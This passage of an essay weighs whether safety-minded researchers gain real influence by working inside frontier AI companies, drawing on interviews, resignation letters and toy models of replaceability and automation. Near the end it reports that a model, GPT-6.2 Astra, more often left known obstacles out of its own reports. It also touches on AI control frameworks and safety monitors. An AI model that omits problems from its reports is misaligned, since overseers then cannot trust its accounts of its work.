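| Staff pressure | Leaders meant to start in November until employees objected or threatened to leave |
| Safety findings | A test result or METR's review changed the plan |
| Congress and public opinion | Policy staff proposed the delay, or leaders timed it to the election or a draft bill |
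| Stock listing | Lawyers, bankers or finance staff influenced the decision or the date of the announcement |
| Practical obstacles | The chips, data or code would not have been ready in November anyway |

A comparison with other companies would also help. Google and Meta faced the same Congress and the same public alarm, and some of their employees also signed the July statement. If companies with equally alarmed but less outspoken staff made no comparable delays, that would strengthen the case for staff influence. The number of Anthropic researchers who threatened to resign between September and November would be even more useful, but probably only the company knows it.

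Employees probably gave Anthropic's leaders the language to describe a slowdown and made one easier to carry out within the company, but no available evidence shows that they forced it. January will be a better test of their influence. By then the election and the listing will be further in the past, and rivals may have released stronger models. If Anthropic's safety staff say that the security work is unfinished and its leaders extend the delay despite falling behind, it will be easier to identify the staff's advice as a cause. If the leaders start pretraining over the staff's objections, the November delay will look more like a decision that Amodei and his co-founders already wanted to make.

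## Arguments over taking a job inside for the sake of influence

Anthropic's leaders decided to delay the company's next training run. Most people who join a frontier AI company because they worry about AI will never have the power to make such a decision, so they have to judge whether the influence they could have without it justifies taking the job.

Many people who advise on this question have a stake in it. Researchers who recommend the work often do it themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a review by a careers nonprofit, discloses that Holden Karnofsky co-founded the nonprofit's largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president. On the other side, Joe Rogero wrote *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025) for the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes the race to build superhuman AI.

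When 80,000 Hours revised its review in 2024, it called the choice complicated. It advised readers not to make influence over a company's culture or decisions a big reason for joining. Such influence could, however, be a bonus for someone who expected to do good there in other ways.

### The case for working inside

A safety method protects people only once a company builds it into a model they use, and insiders know what can prevent that. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the people who choose methods for a frontier model want to know whether a method solves a problem they care about, whether it makes the model worse at anything else, how much it adds to running costs, and how much work it takes to install.

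A monitor that shuts down conversations about cybercrime is useless to a company if it also shuts down many innocent ones, yet academic researchers often don't check how often that happens. Getting a safety technique installed can be even harder. Nanda imagined making Google's Gemini more ethical by strengthening a concept inside the network, much as Anthropic once made a version of Claude that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. This would take very little extra computation, but someone would have to change highly optimised code that many other teams share, and those teams would resist. A separate filter that only reads the model's output would meet less opposition.

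Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave a similar account in an interview with Wiblin in December 2025. He said Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of the others. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah advises outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, and to show them exactly what to do and why it won't damage anything else. His own team now needs people who can get an obvious improvement implemented more than it needs people who can work out the ideal one.

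Shah thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest technical force for making AI systems safe. He leads one, which may bias him, but his description of the obstacles is specific and matches Nanda's. But outside work can also have an effect. Shah said the most useful external work for his team had been Redwood Research's framework for judging how well a company can control an AI it doesn't trust. Nanda advises outsiders to convince a company's safety team, which can then test the idea further and argue for it. He thinks Redwood and METR do this well because they talk to company staff throughout their research. If he is right, outside researchers' influence depends on someone having taken a job inside.

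The hope of being heard when leaders make decisions is less realistic for most recruits. Nanda thinks a researcher can have a lot of influence as a neutral technical adviser whom decision-makers trust, and he credits Shah with steering Google DeepMind largely in this way. Such an adviser has to say when a fear is exaggerated, or nobody will listen when something is worrying. But Nanda said that the vast majority of people who affect safety at Google DeepMind don't work like this. A few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and everyone else supports them by showing that a technique works, making it cheaper or writing the code.

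Wiblin asked Nanda about a doubt raised by Beth Barnes, who founded METR. She thought many technical people had joined AI companies hoping to sway big decisions, although they spent most of their time on research and often lacked the skills to build a consensus. Nanda saw some truth in this. A new researcher who expects to argue about launches will probably be disappointed. But one who gives a senior ally finished code may change the model without arguing with anyone, and that kind of influence would never be visible in public disputes.

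Defenders of these jobs also hope to change colleagues' minds. Engineers who have lunch every day with someone worried about AI may take the danger more seriously than engineers who only talk to each other. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Frontier companies also attract people who are already worried about AI, so having many worried staff doesn't show that colleagues persuaded them.

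Persuasion can also backfire. 80,000 Hours warns that someone who argues badly can make the case for caution look weak, and guesses that criticism is far more persuasive when it comes from a high performer. It recommends spending almost all working time on doing the job well. A safety researcher can easily follow this advice, but someone hired to make models more capable would have to build credibility by speeding up the work they object to.

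The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more cautious reason for joining Anthropic, where he saw a chance to help design the character of its Claude models. He wrote that he was not confident Anthropic was the best place for him, but thought it plausible enough to be worth "getting more direct data on". On this reasoning the job is an experiment, which works only if the person taking it can recognise a bad result and leave.

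### Credibility, speed and a change of outlook

Critics say that sincere safety staff make a company look more careful than it is, so talented people who might have stayed away apply for jobs there, and politicians may see less need for rules. The usual reply is that few customers have heard of research on extreme risks, so companies have cheaper ways to improve their image.

That answers the objection for customers, but it is weaker for recruits, who often know the field. Anthropic employees reassured people that its old scaling policy was binding, and the company later removed the promise to pause. 80,000 Hours says employees are mostly honest, but it tells applicants to discount such assurances because companies tend to end up with people who believe in their decisions. It suggests looking for actions that involve a sacrifice instead. Staff also can't guarantee their employer a lasting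 good reputation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

A second complaint is that safety work helps companies build and sell stronger models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Jan Leike helped to invent, made chatbots easier to control and much easier to sell. If a safety team fixes a fault that would have delayed a launch by two months, the fix makes the model safer but also lets the company release it two months earlier.

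In another part of the interview published by Wiblin, Nanda argued that safety work that never makes a model more useful is probably bad safety work, because the aim is a model that does what people want. He would ask whether the work advances safety more than general ability. He also responded to the suggestion that companies would do commercially useful safety work anyway, saying they would wait until a problem became urgent and then apply the standard fix of training the model on more examples of good behaviour. He expects that fix to fail for deception and wants better tools ready in advance.

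One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that technical safety research at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic does net harm, partly because it helps these companies turn models into products. Hilton, who wrote an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours review, disagreed, and thought that even a job outside safety could be the best step for some readers. His reply shows that a commercial benefit doesn't by itself make safety research harmful, but not that the benefit to safety is larger than the harm from faster progress. The two sides disagree about the size of both.

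The review itself is stricter about such jobs. It says that most roles at a frontier company mainly speed up AI development, and recommends avoiding them unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. It also quotes an anonymous adviser who was less worried, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000 to the field while learning skills that could later help safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to excuse harmful work. The estimate also assumes that a frontier company's recruit contributes as much as an average conference author, and 600 people who each took a job for this reason would together add 10%.

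Insiders may also come to see AI as their employer does. They hear the company's arguments every day from colleagues they like, and they often own shares in it. Defenders of taking these jobs answer that a recruit who is worried about AI also changes the company's outlook. But one recruit meets hundreds of colleagues, so the recruit will usually change more than the company does.

Wiblin asked Nanda whether safety-minded researchers should join companies that care less about safety, where they might be among the few people raising concerns about it. Nanda thought some could have a big impact there, but only if they knew how to get things done in an organisation, made their own opportunities, could work calmly with people they disagreed with, and thought independently. He said that he could hold a very different view from the people around him only with active effort, and that anyone no better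 at this than he is probably shouldn't join.

80,000 Hours recommends that employees keep friends outside the company, so that their whole circle doesn't depend on its success, and save enough money to be able to quit. Some insiders do keep their independence. In the week that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). But resignations are evidence only about people who noticed a conflict and acted on it, since an employee whose views had slowly shifted would see no reason to resign.

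### Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic's staff

The most detailed recent account of such a shift is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). Shaya Zarkesh, who worked on research rather than safety policy, joined Anthropic in October 2024, studied reinforcement learning for models that operate computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. Zarkesh quit about three months before the letter, citing, among other reasons, doubts that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

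The letter argues that good intentions can themselves weaken caution, and it doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. If employees believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks like a way of helping the world, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind.

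Zarkesh describes how the company's strategy changed as a result. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to make models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. The letter cites the pause commitment as one of several policies that Anthropic gave up because of competition. Jacob Coxon had made a similar charge when he resigned in September, writing that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Fortune, 2026).

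The same belief may make it harder for Anthropic to cooperate. The company justifies staying ahead partly by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, so a kinder view of OpenAI would weaken its case for moving fast. Zarkesh fears that this gives staff a reason to keep thinking badly of competitors. Any agreement to slow down will favour some companies over others and be open to reasonable objections. Staff at Anthropic might sincerely reject a proposal on technical grounds without realising that its effect on the company's position had swayed them.

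The letter is good evidence of how the pressure felt to one employee, but it describes no case in which leaders refused a proposed safety measure for fear of falling behind. It also gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next pretraining run and moving researchers to safety work. Those steps put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, so competitive pressure did not block every safety measure. Zarkesh also accepts that a strong competitive position is valuable because it lets Anthropic push the rest of the industry in good directions.

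Zarkesh became aware of much of this motivated reasoning only after leaving, which supports the worry that insiders can't judge their own drift. But Zarkesh had spent the three months since leaving in hundreds of conversations with employees of other companies, people in AI safety and journalists, who could have shaped the letter's new opinion just as colleagues had shaped the old one.

### Steering a company and sounding the alarm

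Rogero thinks nobody who joins a frontier company now will be able to slow the development of superhuman AI from within. A recruit would have to gain influence, avoid adopting the company's outlook, push against its commercial interests and then survive the backlash long enough to matter. Leike did not succeed, although he got further than most, with his own team and a public promise of computing power.

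OpenAI called off GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns, which is evidence that staff can affect a launch. But OpenAI released a stronger model two months later, so the episode doesn't refute Rogero. Whether a job inside looks worthwhile therefore depends a great deal on what the recruit hopes to change. Staff have had some success in making models more honest or better monitored, but there is much less evidence that they can slow the whole race.

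Some people take these jobs so they can warn the public in an emergency. Rogero doubts this plan as well, arguing that companies will keep the most sensitive information for senior staff, that a whistleblower can usually act only once, and that the evidence may never be clear enough to convince outsiders. An employee might therefore keep waiting for better proof until it was too late.

Employees don't always have to choose between silence and one dramatic disclosure. While working at OpenAI as METR's contact, Tomek Korbak helped outsiders investigate the Hugging Face breach, which led to a public report. Such an arrangement lets staff inform outsiders many times, but it needs the employer's permission, and OpenAI dismissed Korbak within weeks of the report. Rogero's objection is strongest where no such arrangement exists.

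### Whether a replacement would have objected as much

A company with a vacancy for a safety researcher will usually fill it, so the person who takes the job can't claim credit for everything they do in it. Some people conclude from this that if worried candidates stay away, companies will hire less worried ones. Others conclude that taking a harmful job does no extra harm, because somebody else would have done it anyway.

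Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice and Ben both want the same safety job. Whoever gets it will see ten risky decisions over several years. Alice would object to six of them and Ben to four, and each objection has a 5% chance of changing the decision. On average, Alice would change 0.3 decisions and Ben 0.2. Alice might credit herself with 0.3, but hiring her instead of Ben adds only 0.1, or one changed decision for every ten such hires.

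The result also depends on what the unsuccessful candidate does. Suppose Alice would change 0.15 decisions at an outside evaluator and Ben would change 0.1, and anyone who finds no such job leaves the field and changes none.

| Who could find a post outside | Total if Alice gets the job | Total if Ben gets the job | Gain from Alice taking it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both | 0.40 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Only Alice | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
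| Only Ben | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |

If Alice could find useful work elsewhere and Ben could not, she would do more good by leaving the job to him, even though she would object more often than he would. The table leaves out how much each hire would speed up capabilities progress. A company that prefers Alice probably expects her to do better work, and if that work also makes its models more capable, hiring her would speed up progress more than hiring Ben would.

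Real candidates don't know any of these numbers, but past staff objections give some idea of who is hard to replace. After Ryan Beiermeister left OpenAI, others at the company continued to oppose erotic chat. Karnofsky, who had helped invent scaling policies, and Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had led a paper with authors from several rival companies, seem harder to replace. The next candidate would probably have shared many of their views but not their contacts.

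An objector also matters more at a company where nobody else would object. One more worried researcher may add little to a debate at a company that already has hundreds. At a careless company, ten people might be the only ones trying to contain a dangerous model. This is the best argument for joining a company with a poor record, although Nanda's list of requirements suggests few people would succeed there.

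A whole team is much harder to replace than one of its members. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to think of companies as efficient markets, where somebody would already be doing anything profitable and nobody would allow anything else, but he came to think this was badly wrong. Staff are busy, and many in machine learning would rather fix today's problems than predict future ones. Useful safety measures that no one opposes may therefore happen very late, or never, without a safety team to push them through. Nanda was defending his own team's usefulness, but ethics staff at other companies also found plenty of work that product teams had left undone.

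### Whether influence shrinks as a company grows

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. Three former employees and two other people who know the company said it has struggled to keep its safety culture now that it has more than 5,000 employees. A spokesperson told Nolan, "We remain true to our vision". Five accounts can't establish what thousands of employees believe, and Anthropic published no figures on the views of its newer staff.

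The number of employees worried about safety can rise while their share of the staff falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of a company's first 100 employees joined because of safety, and that only one in ten of the next 4,900 did. The company would have 570 such employees instead of 80, but they would be 11% of the staff instead of 80%. A larger group can fill more specialist teams and collect more signatures, but its share of the staff matters more for everyday habits, such as whether an engineer who suggests another week of testing expects colleagues to agree.

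Growth also changes who makes decisions. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that in a startup, everyone can know each other and what is going on. A company of more than about 1,000 people has to delegate. Different staff protect different interests, busy decision-makers rely on advisers, and disagreements move up until they reach someone senior enough to settle them. A recruit may not know who that person is. The few advisers whom executives already trust lose less influence as a company grows, because a chief executive can listen closely to only a handful of people however large the company is. Growth therefore probably reduces the influence of the newest and most junior researchers the most.

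Safety researchers' dependence on senior allies is risky, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found when Ilya Sutskever lost his standing with other leaders. A growing company therefore needs formal review procedures more than a startup does.

Anthropic delayed a training run and moved more than 100 technical staff to security and safety when it was larger than ever and had just listed its shares, which doesn't fit a simple story of decline. But founders still led the company and made that choice, so it shows that growth had not removed their caution, but not that ordinary staff had kept their influence. A better test would be to compare how often a safety team's recommendation changed a launch in 2022 and in 2026, allowing for the greater number of launches. Even if one researcher's chance of changing a decision has fallen, each decision now affects far more people, so a job at a large company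 could still matter more than the same job at a small one.

### Staff leverage once AI does the research

Companies listen to researchers partly because researchers are hard to replace. AI agents could make them easier to replace and so reduce their influence. METR has already attributed much of Anthropic's recent speed-up to help from AI.

Help from AI agents doesn't by itself make researchers easy to replace. Someone still has to choose which tasks to hand over and work out which attempts failed, and a person who can direct many agents well may for now be harder to replace than before.

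That could change as agents improve. If agents do a share *a* of a company's research, and a share *s* of the researchers resign, the company at first loses *s*(1 − *a*) of its research output, assuming the agents keep working without the people who left. The table uses invented inputs to show the loss if 20% of researchers resign.

| Share of research done by agents | Output lost |
|---:|---:|
| None | 20% |
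| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 2% |

The assumption may fail if all the work has to wait for a few people to decide which experiments to run. Their departure could then stop most of the work, no matter how much of it the agents do. Automation might give those few people more leverage than any researcher has today, while most of their colleagues lose theirs. Safety staff who wanted to influence the company would then have to persuade those few people.

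Some of safety researchers' leverage already comes from people who build models. Coxon worked on pretraining, and many of the researchers executives were trying to keep in October worked mainly on something other than safety. Even if safety research proves unusually hard to automate, safety staff could lose influence when the company no longer needs to please the worried engineers who support them.

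Influence through evidence depends less on scarcity, because a test result can stop a launch even if the tester is easy to replace. But if agents also run the tests, executives may no longer need a researcher to tell them what the results mean. Relying on the agents alone would be unwise, because OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A company with good judgement would keep people who could check such reports, but a company in a hurry might not.

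Shah expects AI to speed up safety research and research on making models more capable by about the same amount, because the two kinds of work are similar. He told Wiblin that this holds only if companies are willing to devote computing power to safety research. Researchers would then, like Leike, have to ask executives for chips, and they would have less bargaining power if AI agents could do the researchers' jobs.

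Automation could also leave fewer employees able to witness a danger. A training run that once needed dozens of people might need three, and a company could choose those three for their loyalty. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a danger, but that protection does little good if no employee sees the danger. Staff who still have leverage therefore have reason to use it to secure arrangements that would last after their leverage is gone, such as permanent access for outside evaluators and a written right to speak to them.
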